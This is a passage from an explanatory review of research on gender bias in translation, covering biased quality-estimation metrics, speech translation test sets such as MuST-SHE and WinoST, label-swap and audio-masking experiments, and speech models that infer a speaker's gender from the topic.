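| Into English, speech | 53.1 | 55.0 | 3.5% |

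"Feminine" and "masculine" describe the reference in the first two rows and the source in the last two. The paper summarises the first result as a preference of about 10% for the masculine. The 10% is a relative difference in chrF, so it doesn't mean that 10% more of the translations were masculine.

The synthetic voice in a recording of "I'm a homemaker" may also sound male or female, and a direct system could use that as a cue to gender that the written sentence doesn't give. The voice probably explains little of the result, though, because a cascade in which NLLB translated Whisper's transcripts had almost the same difference, 11.2%.

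When the model translated speech into English text, the masculine recordings scored higher than the feminine ones in 15 of 18 languages. The largest differences were in Tamil (6.4 points) and Urdu (5.0). The recordings might contribute to these differences. If the text-to-speech program pronounced feminine forms less clearly, their translations would be worse regardless of how the translation model treats gender. In Arabic, the feminine recordings scored higher, the reverse of the result on written text, and the researchers suspected that they had used the wrong language code in the text-to-speech program. Transcribing the synthetic recordings and comparing the error rates for the two genders would help to locate such problems.

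### Metrics that score feminine forms lower

BLEU and chrF only count matches, so they give a perfect score to any output identical to its reference, whatever its gender. Many newer metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. Some of them, called quality estimation metrics, score a translation against the source sentence, without a reference. This makes them convenient, but they can learn a gender bias from their training data.

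*Watching the Watchers* tested 11 quality estimation metrics on pairs of human translations that differed only in gender. Seven were trained neural metrics, and four were general language models prompted to give a score from 0 to 100. When the English did not specify gender, both translations were equally valid and should have received the same score. For most metrics and languages, the feminine translation scored lower.

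The shortfall is usually small. *FairQE* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios between 0.978 and 0.994 in six languages for CometKiwi 22, one of the trained metrics. But for the larger CometKiwi 23 XL, the ratio in French was 0.903.

Small score differences can matter because developers often score large collections of translated text and keep only translations above a cutoff for training. With a typical cutoff of 0.8, filtering with CometKiwi 23 XXL would keep 75% of the masculine Italian translations in *Watching the Watchers* and 63% of the feminine ones, although the content was the same. Most of the metrics also gave gender-neutral translations lower scores than gendered ones.

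The researchers then used the pairs in MT-GenEval, where the English states the gender and only one form is right. They counted an error whenever a metric scored the wrong form at least as high as the right one. The table gives averages over eight languages for five of the metrics.

| Metric | Error rate | Errors for women relative to men | Score of correct feminine translations relative to correct masculine ones |
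| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 | 0.997 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 1.003 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 0.988 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 | 1.001 |

The error rates were more unequal when the cue was in the previous sentence. When the researchers gave CometKiwi 22 that sentence and its translation, the error rate was 28% for women and 10% for men.

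A ratio close to 1 doesn't show that a metric is fair, because a metric that can't distinguish the two gender forms will also have a ratio close to 1. Such a metric is useless for detecting gender errors. Mistral 7B, one of the language models, had an average ratio of 0.996 when the gender was left open. But in the test with the previous sentence, it gave the right and wrong forms the same score in 85% of cases.

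### What this does to a quality gap

If researchers calculate the quality gap with one of these metrics instead of BLEU, the metric's bias can widen or narrow the gap. Correct feminine translations may score lower than equally good masculine ones, which widens it. But wrongly using the masculine for a woman may lower the score less than the opposite error would, which narrows it. The net effect depends on how often the system gets gender wrong.

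The last column of the table isolates the first effect, because it uses only correct human translations. The effect is less than half a percent for most metrics. In Spanish, however, xCOMET XL scored the correct feminine translations 2.5% lower, so a quality gap of that size could appear even if the system translated every sentence perfectly.

Researchers can check for this by scoring the human references as well as the system's outputs and subtracting one gap from the other:

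adjusted gap = (masculine output score − feminine output score) − (masculine reference score − feminine reference score)

Suppose the outputs score 0.85 for men and 0.81 for women, while the references score 0.90 and 0.88. The raw gap is 0.04, and subtracting the 0.02 gap in the references leaves 0.02.

The correction assumes that the metric has the same bias on machine translations as on human ones, which is only roughly true. *Watching the Watchers* also tested Google Translate outputs, keeping only pairs with the right gender in both translations and similar BLEU scores. In French, CometKiwi 23 XXL scored the feminine outputs 2.4% higher than the masculine ones, compared with 0.6% for the human references. The correction also doesn't remove the second effect, because the references contain no gender errors.

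A further problem arises if developers use the same metric to choose translations. In one experiment, the researchers had TowerInstruct produce 50 candidate translations of each sentence and picked the one that a metric scored highest. Choosing with CometKiwi 22 made the outputs slightly more masculine than ordinary decoding did, while choosing with CometKiwi 23 XXL made them slightly less masculine. Choosing with either metric raised the overall quality score.

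FairQE, a system Jang and colleagues published in April 2026, is meant to correct the metric itself. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, looks for gender cues in the source and then writes versions of the translation in the other genders, including a neutral one. A conventional metric scores all the versions. The language model also gives its own score, with instructions to treat valid genders equally and to penalise a gender that contradicts the source.

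The final score is a weighted average of the two:

final score = *w* × language model's score + (1 − *w*) × metric's score

The weight *w* grows with the bias the system detects. For a sentence with open gender, the bias *b* is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores for the different versions, and *w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*). The language model's score counts for 9% of the total when *b* is 0.02 and for half when *b* is 0.2.

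With CometKiwi 22 as the conventional metric, this raised the average ratio of feminine to masculine scores from 0.985 to 0.994 when the source left the gender open, closing more than half of the gap to equal scores. The language model's score alone gave a ratio of 0.983, so the improvement came from combining the two. When the source stated the gender, the share of pairs in which the right form scored higher rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi, but only by 2.3 points in Arabic and 0.5 in German, where it was already at least 95%. In a separate English–German test, agreement with human quality ratings also rose from 0.743 to 0.812 on a combined measure.

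These results don't yet show that FairQE is suitable for measuring a quality gap. For sentences with a stated gender, Jang and colleagues report how often the right form scores higher than the wrong one, but measuring a quality gap depends on whether a correct translation about a woman scores the same as a correct translation about a man. Anyone using FairQE to measure the gap would first need to check this by scoring the human references.

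## What do recordings of real speakers show about speech translation?

Much of the evidence on gender in speech translation comes from MuST-SHE, a test set Bentivogli and colleagues drew from TED talks. MuST-SHE swaps gender only in the reference translations, so its gender gap for words that refer to the speaker comes from comparing sentences women said with different sentences men said.

A gap could therefore have causes other than the speaker's gender. The women may have talked about subjects with less familiar vocabulary, or described themselves with job titles that the system usually makes masculine. Their recordings may also have been harder to recognise.

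### When only the voice shows the gender

In 2020, Bentivogli and colleagues tested a direct system, a cascade, and a version of the cascade that received the speaker's gender as a label with each transcript. The table shows the English–Italian results for words that refer to the speaker, as shares of all annotated words. The remaining words appeared in neither gender.

| System | Women: feminine (right) | Women: masculine (wrong) | Men: masculine (right) | Men: feminine (wrong) |
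| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cascade | 15.9% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct | 26.7% | 27.2% | 46.3% | 6.8% |
| Cascade with gender label | 43.0% | 10.4% | 48.5% | 2.9% |

For women, the cascade used the masculine form more than twice as often as the feminine form. The direct system used the two about equally often, and the cascade with the label used the feminine form four times as often as the masculine. Among covered words, the gender gap was 45 points for the cascade, 38 for the direct system and 14 for the cascade with the label. The order was the same in French.

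The cascade scored 24.1 BLEU on the whole Italian test set, and the direct system scored 21.5. A developer who looked only at BLEU, which measures general translation quality, would have chosen the cascade, even though it misgendered women more often.

The cascade's results also suggest how much the women's and men's sentences differ. Its translation component received only text, so if the sentences were comparable, it should have used masculine forms equally often for both groups. Instead, it used them for 68% of the covered words in the women's sentences and 77% in the men's. In French, the figures were 65% and 79%. Some of this difference could be chance, but the women's sentences probably also contained more words that the system associates with women.

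The direct system used masculine forms for 50% of the women's covered words and 87% of the men's, a difference of 37 points. If the sentences account for about 8 of these points, as they did for the cascade, the voice accounts for the other 28 or so. The same calculation gives about 18 points for the voice in French. These are rough estimates, because the two systems may respond differently to the same words, but they suggest that the direct system used the voice.

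### When the words show the gender

The systems rank differently in the part of MuST-SHE where a pronoun, a name or a noun such as "mom" shows the person's gender. For feminine words in Italian, the cascade was right 48.9% of the time and wrong 15.7%, while the direct system was right 40.6% and wrong 20.5%. The direct system was also the weakest on feminine words in French. The results for masculine words were mixed.

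One reason is that the transcript now contains the cue, so the cascade loses nothing by discarding the voice. Another is that the cascade had far more training data. Its Italian translation component was trained on 70 million sentence pairs, and recordings with translations are much scarcer.

The voice can also mislead a direct system here, and the label can mislead the cascade, for example when a man talks about a female classmate. For feminine words, the correct-minus-wrong difference was 1.8 points lower in Italian and 1.3 points lower in French with the label than without it, but these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

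*Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego, 2020) provides a more controlled test of cues in the words. Its test set, WinoST, consists of about six hours of audio in which one American woman reads all 3,888 WinoMT sentences. The "he" and "she" versions of a sentence therefore have the same speaker and almost the same words, unlike the women's and men's sentences in MuST-SHE. WinoST is scored the same way as WinoMT.

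They tested a direct system trained on TED talks. The last column gives the accuracy of the best commercial text system that Stanovsky and colleagues tested on the written sentences in 2019.

| Language | Accuracy on speech | ΔG | ΔS | Best accuracy on text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 51.0% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 74.1% |
| Spanish | 45.2% | 25.7 | 12.3 | 59.4% |
| French | 43.2% | 13.7 | 14.5 | 63.6% |
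| Italian | 37.3% | 23.6 | 5.6 | 42.4% |

In German, the system's accuracy is 51%, closer to that of the coin-flipping system than to that of the perfect one, although ΔG and ΔS alone show almost no bias. In Spanish, it translated a sentence about a male nurse with the right pronoun, "él", but wrote "la enfermera" for the nurse.

Using one reader keeps the voice constant, but her voice can still affect the results. A direct system that wrongly applied her gender to the people in the sentence would produce more feminine forms. This would raise its feminine accuracy, lower its masculine accuracy and could hide a masculine default. Researchers would need a second set of recordings, read by a man, to detect this effect.

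### Cascades in 2024

Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*, extended MuST-SHE to English–German speech. They scored 13 systems, all cascades, that four teams had entered in that year's evaluation for the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy over covered words.

| Where the cue is | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy |
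| --- | --- | --- |
| In the words | 85.1–87.6% | 79.2–83.3% |
| Not in the words (speaker-referring) | 39.1–68.2% | 65.4–87.0% |

When the words showed the gender, every system did slightly better on feminine forms. But they all did better on masculine forms when a speaker said something like "I'm a journalist", which in German needs "Journalist" for a man and "Journalistin" for a woman. In such cases, seven of the 13 systems used the wrong gender for women more often than the right one.

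Combining the two kinds of words hides this. The system with the best overall accuracy, 83.0%, scored 84.4% on feminine words and 81.7% on masculine ones. On words that refer to the speaker, it scored 68.2% on feminine words and 85.7% on masculine ones, but these words have little effect on the overall result because they make up only about a fifth of the test.

The German test of speaker-referring words is small, with 23 segments by women and 23 by men. On feminine forms, the best system got 15 of 22 words right and the worst got 9 of 23. A single word changes the score by more than four points, so the ranking of the systems means little. The direction of the gap is more reliable because it is the same for all 13 systems, although several came from the same team and probably made similar errors.

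These results again show that the women's and men's sentences differ. None of the systems could use the voice for translation, yet all used masculine forms more often for men than for women, by 6 to 54 points. Subject matter and stereotyped occupations could explain some of this difference. Most teams also divided the talks into segments themselves, so some systems may have received a neighbouring sentence that contained a cue to the speaker's gender. High accuracy for both genders is therefore not enough to establish that a system uses the speaker's voice.

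### Why newer designs can lose the speaker's gender

Direct systems have also changed since 2020. In the older encoder–decoder design, an encoder turns audio into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder produces the translation from them. Both parts learn together from translated speech. Many newer systems instead use an adapter to connect a speech encoder to an existing text translation model. The adapter compresses the encoder's vectors and converts them into the kind the translation model normally receives from text.

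In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) tested whether information about the speaker's gender survives this conversion. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the vectors whether a speaker uses "he" or "she". They compared an encoder–decoder system with two newer ones, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian. A probe score near 50 is close to guessing. COMET is a neural metric of general translation quality.

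| System | Probe before adapter | Probe on final vectors | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoder–decoder | No adapter | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

In ZeroSwot, the speaker's gender was easy to recover before the adapter but hard to recover after it. SeamlessM4T had less of this information to begin with and lost most of it. Written sentences have no pitch or voice quality, so an adapter that makes speech resemble text has little need to preserve them. The translation model then has to assign gender without cues from the voice, much as a cascade does, and tends to default to the masculine.

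Differences in audio quality can't explain SeamlessM4T's gap of 76 points. Coverage was about 62% for both women and men, and the COMET scores were 79.5 for women and 81.2 for men. If the system had failed to recognize the speech in the women's recordings, both measures should have been much lower for women. ZeroSwot's COMET score was slightly higher for women than for men.

Fucci and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the probe's score and gender accuracy across the three systems and three languages (R² = 0.99). The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the nine points come from only three systems, which were also trained differently. In addition, a probe can show that information is present, but not that the system uses it.

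The lost information also doesn't explain how strong the masculine default is. The probe did poorly on the final vectors of both newer systems, but SeamlessM4T used masculine forms for 86% of the women's covered words, compared with 49% for ZeroSwot, so the translation model's tendencies must matter too.

Other results suggest that speech vectors can resemble text vectors and still carry information about the speaker's gender. *Contrastive Learning for Task-Independent SpeechLLM-Pretraining* (2024) trained language models to accept speech by pulling the vectors for speech and its transcript closer together. On MuST-SHE, the best of these models was 6.2 points more accurate on gender than a cascade, averaged over the languages. It should have done no better than the cascade if this training always removed the speaker's gender. A model trained to transcribe speech instead was only 1.9 points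 above the cascade.

A direct design also doesn't guarantee that a system uses the speaker's voice well. Conti and colleagues tested two direct systems in three languages on words that refer to the speaker, such as the translation of "born" in "I was born". A Transformer, the standard architecture, had a feminine accuracy of 77% to 81% and a masculine accuracy of 91% to 94%. A Conformer, which adds layers that process short stretches of sound, had a feminine accuracy of 39% to 50% and a masculine accuracy of 73% to 77%.

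### Correcting the training data

A direct system can learn not to use the speaker's voice, even though it receives it. *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline system at Microsoft that was trained on about 75,000 hours of English speech. Human translations would have been too expensive at that scale, so Microsoft's text translation service translated the transcripts. The service couldn't tell a speaker's gender from a sentence like "I am a teacher", and it usually used masculine forms. The speech system therefore learned from millions of examples to translate women and men the same way.

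Bansal and colleagues corrected a small part of the data in four steps:

1. They selected recordings whose transcripts contained a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my", since most other sentences need no gender for the speaker. This left 19.4% of the data.
2. From these they took 2 million recordings, half by women and half by men.
3. They had GPT-4 rewrite the translations in the speaker's gender without changing the gender of anyone else mentioned.
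4. They trained the existing system further on the result, mixed with some unchanged translations to preserve its general quality. They also added a training objective that rewards the encoder for identifying the speaker's gender.

GPT-4's rewriting wasn't perfect. In a check on MuST-SHE's development data, it produced the right gender for the speaker 94% of the time in Spanish and 93% in Italian. This was still far better than the original translations, and the effect on the system was large:

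| Language | Feminine accuracy before | Feminine accuracy after | Masculine accuracy before | Masculine accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 10.1% | 87.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Italian | 8.8% | 84.7% | 96.6% | 96.1% |

The gender gap fell from 88 points to 10 in Spanish and from 88 to 11 in Italian, almost entirely because women's results improved. BLEU on the women's sentences rose from 32.6 to 36.5 in Spanish and from 24.7 to 27.2 in Italian, as expected when more gender endings match the reference. BLEU fell by less than one point on the men's sentences. Accuracy also rose slightly where the words showed the gender, by 1.6 points in Spanish and 3.1 in Italian.

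This is stronger evidence than a comparison of women with men. Both versions of the system translated the same recordings, so differences in topic or audio quality can't explain the improvement. The improvement also shows that the earlier failure wasn't due to missing information in the audio. Bansal and colleagues changed the training data and the encoder's objective together, though the added objective made less difference when the training mix contained more of the corrected translations.

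Models from other companies had the same problem. In the same study, Canary, a speech model from Nvidia, had a feminine accuracy of 10.8% in Spanish, and SeamlessM4T had 2.5%. Fucci and colleagues got a higher figure for SeamlessM4T in Spanish, 12.1%, perhaps because they used a different version of the model or more of the test set. Both figures mean that SeamlessM4T almost always used masculine forms for women.

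Choosing gendered forms based on the speaker's voice will still give some speakers the wrong form. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained another version that lets users choose masculine forms, feminine forms, or an automatic setting. With the automatic setting, feminine accuracy was about 81% in both languages, slightly lower than in the version without a choice.

### Language models that accept speech

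The newest direct systems are general language models that accept audio. Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, tested six of them on WinoST, along with 12 cascades and three other speech systems. Their measure is a relative gap:

relative gap = 100 × (masculine F1 − feminine F1) / masculine F1

A value of 50 means the feminine F1 is half the masculine F1, so these figures aren't comparable with ΔG. The table gives averages over German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese.

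| System | Relative gap |
| --- | --- |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 65.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 48.1 |
| Spire | 14.5 |
| DeSTA2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 12.2 |
| Voxtral | 8.6 |
| Four cascades with Gemma3 | 25.2 to 26.5 |
| Four cascades with Aya | 17.7 to 19.0 |
| Four cascades with Tower+ | −4.2 to −3.1 |

Papi and colleagues built cascades by combining each of four speech recognisers with each of three language models. Changing the recogniser moved the gap by less than two points, while changing the language model moved it by up to 30. So when the words contain the cue, the bias comes mostly from the language model, which writes the translation. Tower+ was tuned for translation, and a model from the same family had the highest pair accuracy on written sentences in Manna and colleagues' November 2026 study.

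Papi and colleagues also compared overall translation quality for female and male speakers on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud. All but one system translated women's and men's speech about equally well, with differences ranging from 0.9% in favour of men to 2.4% in favour of women. OWSM, an open speech model, scored 8.5% to 9.6% better for men. Neither FLEURS nor WinoST tests words that refer to the speaker, so a small gap on WinoST doesn't show that Voxtral or Qwen3-Omni would use feminine forms for a woman describing herself.

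Such models may infer a speaker's gender from stereotypes as well as from the voice. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) asked five speech models, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5, for a speaker's gender. The answers depended more on the topic's gender stereotype than on the voice, but the study didn't test translation into languages with grammatical gender.

Speech models are also bad at detecting these errors. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave metrics English audio from MuST-SHE with two translations, one in the speaker's gender and one in the opposite gender. A metric passed if it scored the correct translation higher. BLASER, which compares the audio directly with the translation, passed about 52% of the time, close to chance. Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts speech, often gave both translations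 the same score, and instructing it to consider the voice did not consistently help.

A probe could still recover the speaker's gender from Qwen2.5-Omni's internal vectors, though the model's scores didn't depend on it. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the data used to train quality metrics contains too few examples in which the voice changes the right answer. Similarly, training on Microsoft's original translations didn't reward its system for using the voice. Researchers who want to score words that refer to the speaker therefore still have to match them against correct and swapped references.

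## What happens when only the voice or the gender label is changed?

The sentences in real talks can hint at the speaker's gender even without the voice. Züfle and colleagues included a text-only metric, CometKiwi 22, in their test on MuST-SHE. It gave the higher score to the translation that matched the speaker's gender in 61.5% of the Spanish pairs, 60.6% of the French and 55.2% of the Italian. A metric that always scored the masculine translation higher would be right about half the time.

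Keeping the words fixed and changing only the voice, the gender label or part of the audio is a stricter test than comparing women's talks with men's, because differences in wording can't explain a change in the translation.

When the voice or the label changes, the effect is easy to calculate:

effect of the swap = share of feminine forms with the female cue − share of feminine forms with the male cue

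A system that ignores the cue has an effect of 0, and one that always follows it has an effect of 100 points. If the correct form is the one that matches the cue, the effect equals masculine accuracy plus feminine accuracy minus 100, so it differs from the gender gap. A system that always uses the masculine has an effect of 0 and a gap of 100 points, while one that picks the gender at random with equal probability has an expected value of 0 for both.

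### A male voice with a female label

Gaido and colleagues changed the label in 2020. They started with a direct system that received no label and trained it further in two ways. The first version was a single model that received a marker for the speaker's gender before it began the translation. The second used two specialised models, one trained further on women's talks and one on men's, and the label determined which model translated a recording. The labels came from the pronouns in the speakers' TED profiles.

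They then gave each recording the opposite label and used MuST-SHE's swapped references as the correct answers. The talks included almost no speakers whose voices might mislead a system, so the experiment was meant to imitate them.

The single model mixed the signals from the voice and the label. In Italian, it used the label's gender for 45.8% of covered words when a male voice had a female label, and for 38.2% when a female voice had a male label. The specialised models did so for 64.6% and 94.2% of covered words, respectively.

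The paper also gives results for the same recordings with their true labels, so readers can calculate the label's effect. The table shows the share of covered words that were feminine.

| System | Recordings | Female label | Male label | Effect of the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, Italian | Women | 69.8% | 61.8% | 8.0 |
| | Men | 45.8% | 36.3% | 9.5 |
| Single model, French | Women | 65.8% | 44.2% | 21.6 |
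| | Men | 45.1% | 25.0% | 20.1 |
| Specialised models, Italian | Women | 79.8% | 5.8% | 74.1 |
| | Men | 64.6% | 5.0% | 59.6 |
| Specialised models, French | Women | 79.3% | 5.8% | 73.6 |
| | Men | 59.7% | 6.2% | 53.5 |

In Italian, the label had little influence on the single model. Each group of speakers has only about 230 covered words, so an effect of 8 or 10 points could be partly chance. The recording mattered more than the label. With the same label, the women's recordings produced 24 to 26 points more feminine forms than the men's, because of the voices, the wording or both.

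Most of the improvement on the women's covered words in Italian came from the further training rather than the label. The original system used feminine forms for 33.6% of these words. The single model used them for 69.8% with the true label and 61.8% with the wrong one. A test with only true labels would have made it look as if the label had doubled feminine accuracy.

Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised models rely only on the label. This fits the model trained on men's talks, which used masculine forms for about 94% of the women's words. It fits the other model less well, which produced 15 to 20 percentage points fewer feminine forms for men's recordings than for women's. The male voices may have influenced its output, or the men's sentences may contain more words that the model associates with men.

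*How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models* (Gaido, Fucci and colleagues, 2023) traces the single model's behaviour to the order of training. It compares a model that received labels only in further training with one that received them from the start, again translating from English into Italian. The effects below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| System | Effect of the label, women's recordings | Effect of the label, men's recordings |
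| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model, labels added in further training | 31.4 | 25.1 |
| Specialised models | 54.2 | 48.6 |
| Single model, labels from the start | 77.4 | 61.7 |

A model that first learns to translate without labels learns to use the voice, and further training doesn't fully undo this. To reduce the model's reliance on the voice, the researchers altered the voices in 80% of the recordings used for further training, so that the voice conflicted with the label more often than it matched. The effect of the label rose only to 38 points for women's recordings and 29 for men's.

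The model with labels from the start still defaulted to masculine forms. It used them for 93.4% of covered words when a female voice had a male label, but used feminine forms for only 69.0% when a male voice had a female label.

### Changing the label at translation time

Both approaches require training a system on labelled speech recordings, either from the start or as further training. In *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to apply the label to an existing system while it translates.

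Their method uses the fact that a speech translation system also learns which words tend to follow one another in the target language. This internal language model leans towards the masculine because most of the talks in the training data are by men. The researchers reduced its influence and added an external language model trained on text in which the writers refer to themselves in one gender. The feminine Spanish text, for example, includes "soy nueva en esta zona" (I am new to this area). For a recording *x*, the system chooses the translation *y* with the highest value of

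log *p*(*y* | *x*) − β₁ log *p*internal(*y*) + β₂ log *p*external(*y*)

The first term is the original system's probability, and the weights β₁ and β₂ control how strongly the language models affect the choice. The label determines whether the external model is feminine or masculine. To estimate the internal model, the researchers fed the system's decoder an average of the audio vectors from the training data instead of a particular recording.

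The conflict test was repeated in Spanish, French and Italian. On average, the output had the label's gender for 70.6% of covered words when a female voice had a male label, and for 58.1% when a male voice had a female label. Specialised models trained on the same data scored 83.0% and 54.7%. Replacing the true label with the false one changed the new method's results by about 48 points for women's recordings and 42 for men's.

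The paper also lists conflict scores of 50.9% and 26.1% for the original system. These are its usual error rates for women and men, because it received no label to swap and so produced the same translations as before.

General quality scores also fell in the conflict test. Against the swapped references, the original system scored 30.5 BLEU, the specialised models 28.2 and the new method 28.0. The two methods that used the label matched more of the swapped gendered words but still scored lower, so they must have matched fewer of the other words. Fucci and colleagues suggest that models trained on one gender's language also learn other differences between how women and men speak. The swapped reference for a man's talk has feminine endings but keeps the rest of his wording, so a model that moves towards women's typical wording will match less of it.

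If this explanation is right, changing the label changes more than gender. Human readers would have to compare the outputs to find out whether the translations were also worse.

### Removing part of the audio

The label tests show how far a label can override the voice, but not which parts of the voice a system uses. To investigate this, Conti and colleagues masked small parts of the recordings, using a method from *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025).

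The method divides a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time, into regions. It repeatedly sets a random selection of regions to zero and records how the model's choice between two forms changes, such as "curiosa" and "curioso" for "curious". Let *F* and *M* be the probabilities of the feminine and masculine forms before masking, and *F*′ and *M*′ the probabilities after it. For a word that the model made feminine, a region's score is the average of

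*F* / (*F* + *M*) − *F*′ / (*F*′ + *M*′)

over all the trials in which that region was masked. A high score means that the feminine form loses ground to the masculine one when the region is missing.

Dividing by the sum keeps the score focused on gender. A model usually gives one form nearly all the probability, so a plain difference in probabilities mostly finds the parts of the audio the model needs to recognise the word at all. When the researchers used the plain difference in French and masked the top 2% of the audio, fewer than 20% of the outputs contained either form of the word. With the ratio, more than 30% still did after 20% of the audio was masked.

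As a final check, the researchers masked the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the spectrogram and tested whether the output switched to the other gender. They counted a switch only if the output still contained one of the two gendered forms, because a synonym or a garbled sentence would show nothing about gender.

Conti and colleagues applied this to words that refer to the speaker, using the Transformer and the Conformer whose accuracy they had compared. Masking switched the gender in 37% to 47% of cases, depending on the model and language. In the Transformer, it switched 52% to 67% of the feminine forms but only 19% to 25% of the masculine ones. Manna and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they switched off attention heads in text models. In both experiments, the models mostly kept masculine forms without the cue that feminine forms depended on.

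Conti and colleagues also removed the audio by replacing the encoder's output with zeros. The masculine form made up 68% to 71% of these words' uses in the training data, but without audio the Transformer gave it an average probability of 74% to 81% relative to the feminine. Even among the words that the full system had made feminine, the masculine was more probable without audio for 70% to 78%, so the audio must have reversed the order in those cases. In one example, the relative probability of the masculine "diventato" (become) was 85% without audio and 1% with it.

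### Why the word "I" matters

When masking switched the gender, "I" was the most influential word (the one with the highest score) in 36% to 46% of the Transformer's cases. Including "my", "me", "I'm" and similar words raises the share to between 43% and 54%. For the Conformer, all these words together had the highest score in only 15% to 20% of switched cases.

The Transformer was also much more accurate, especially on feminine words (77% to 81%, compared with 39% to 50% for the Conformer). Conti and colleagues conclude that the Transformer links a gendered word to the speaker through the first-person pronoun, much as a text system links "baker" to "she". Unlike a written "I", which has no gender, a recorded "I" includes the speaker's voice.

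The masking evidence for this link is ambiguous because masking "I" removes the word as well as the voice. The model may switch to the masculine because it has lost either the speaker's voice or the information that the sentence is about the speaker. Replacing only the voice on the word "I" would separate the two explanations. A comparison of two architectures also can't establish that the use of pronouns caused the Transformer's higher accuracy, since the architectures differ in other ways.

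Neither model was among the best of its time in overall quality. The researchers chose them because both had been trained only on a public collection of talks, so the models' output could be compared with the training data. The result may not carry over to newer systems such as ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T. Fucci and colleagues found that these systems lose most of the information about the speaker's gender before translation, so changing the voice would probably have little effect on them.

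The scores also show which frequencies matter. They were highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, the range of the formants, which are resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and are typically lower in men. Researchers had often assumed that systems recognise gender by pitch, which lies between about 80 and 350 Hz. Pitch may still contribute, because the masked regions included part of the pitch range in 99.9% of the Transformer's switched cases.

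### The same passage in a male and a female voice

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues published an experiment that changed the speaker's voice. They used 90 short first-person passages in English, Spanish and Mandarin. A third covered topics associated with men, a third covered topics associated with women, and a third covered neutral topics. A language model wrote the passages, and a person fluent in all three languages checked that no word revealed the speaker's gender. A male and a female synthetic voice then read each passage, which gave 180 recordings.

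The researchers played the recordings to five speech models and asked each to say in one word whether the speaker sounded like a man or a woman. The table shows how often the answer was wrong.

| Model | Topic and voice agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
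| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o-audio had the worst results across the three languages, with wrong answers in 90% of cases when the topic clashed with the voice and 2% when they agreed. The other models were wrong less often on clashing recordings, but the topic had a statistically significant effect on all five models. With the voice held fixed, each step from a masculine to a neutral topic, or from neutral to feminine, multiplied the odds of a "female" answer by between 1.7 and 24. Differences between languages are less certain because each model had only 20 clashing recordings per language, so one answer changes the result by five percentage points.

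A model that judged only by topic would be right whenever topic and voice agreed, so, contrary to Liu and colleagues' argument, low error rates on those recordings don't show that the models had access to the gender of the voice. The neutral passages are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 was wrong on only 3% of them, so it could tell the voices apart, yet a clashing topic often changed its answer. GPT-4o-audio was wrong on 29%, which suggests that the voice had some influence, but its answer matched the topic every time topic and voice clashed in English. GLM-4-Voice was close to guessing even on neutral passages.

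The topic also affected the models' choice of pronoun. When asked for a one-sentence summary with "he" or "she", GPT-4o-audio used the feminine pronoun in 8% of summaries for masculine topics, 22% for neutral ones and 52% for feminine ones. Half of the recordings in each group had a female voice, so a model that matched the pronoun to the voice would have used the feminine one in about 50% of summaries for each group.

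These results concern the gender that a model states, not the gendered endings in a translation. The study used translation from Spanish and Mandarin into English as a control, to see whether models mention a speaker's gender when the task doesn't require it. The translations stayed in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns for the speaker.

### Checking that only the perceived gender has changed

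A direct test for translation would be to play the same English sentence in a male and a female voice and compare the gendered endings in the output. None of these experiments did this. The result would depend on whether the two voices differed only in perceived gender, which is difficult to ensure.

Liu and colleagues checked their recordings before giving them to any model, because the synthetic voices might have read some topics more expressively than others and so sounded more feminine or masculine. The first check required two separate gender classifiers to assign every recording the intended gender, and both did so for all 180. The second required that, within each voice, the topic have no effect on average pitch, on how strongly each classifier leaned towards one gender, or on a combined measure that also included formants.

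One of these measures, a classifier's score, did vary with topic in Spanish, by up to 0.007 (*p* = 0.018). This variation didn't follow the stereotypes, and the male and female voices were about 13 apart on the same scale, so the variation probably had no effect on the results.

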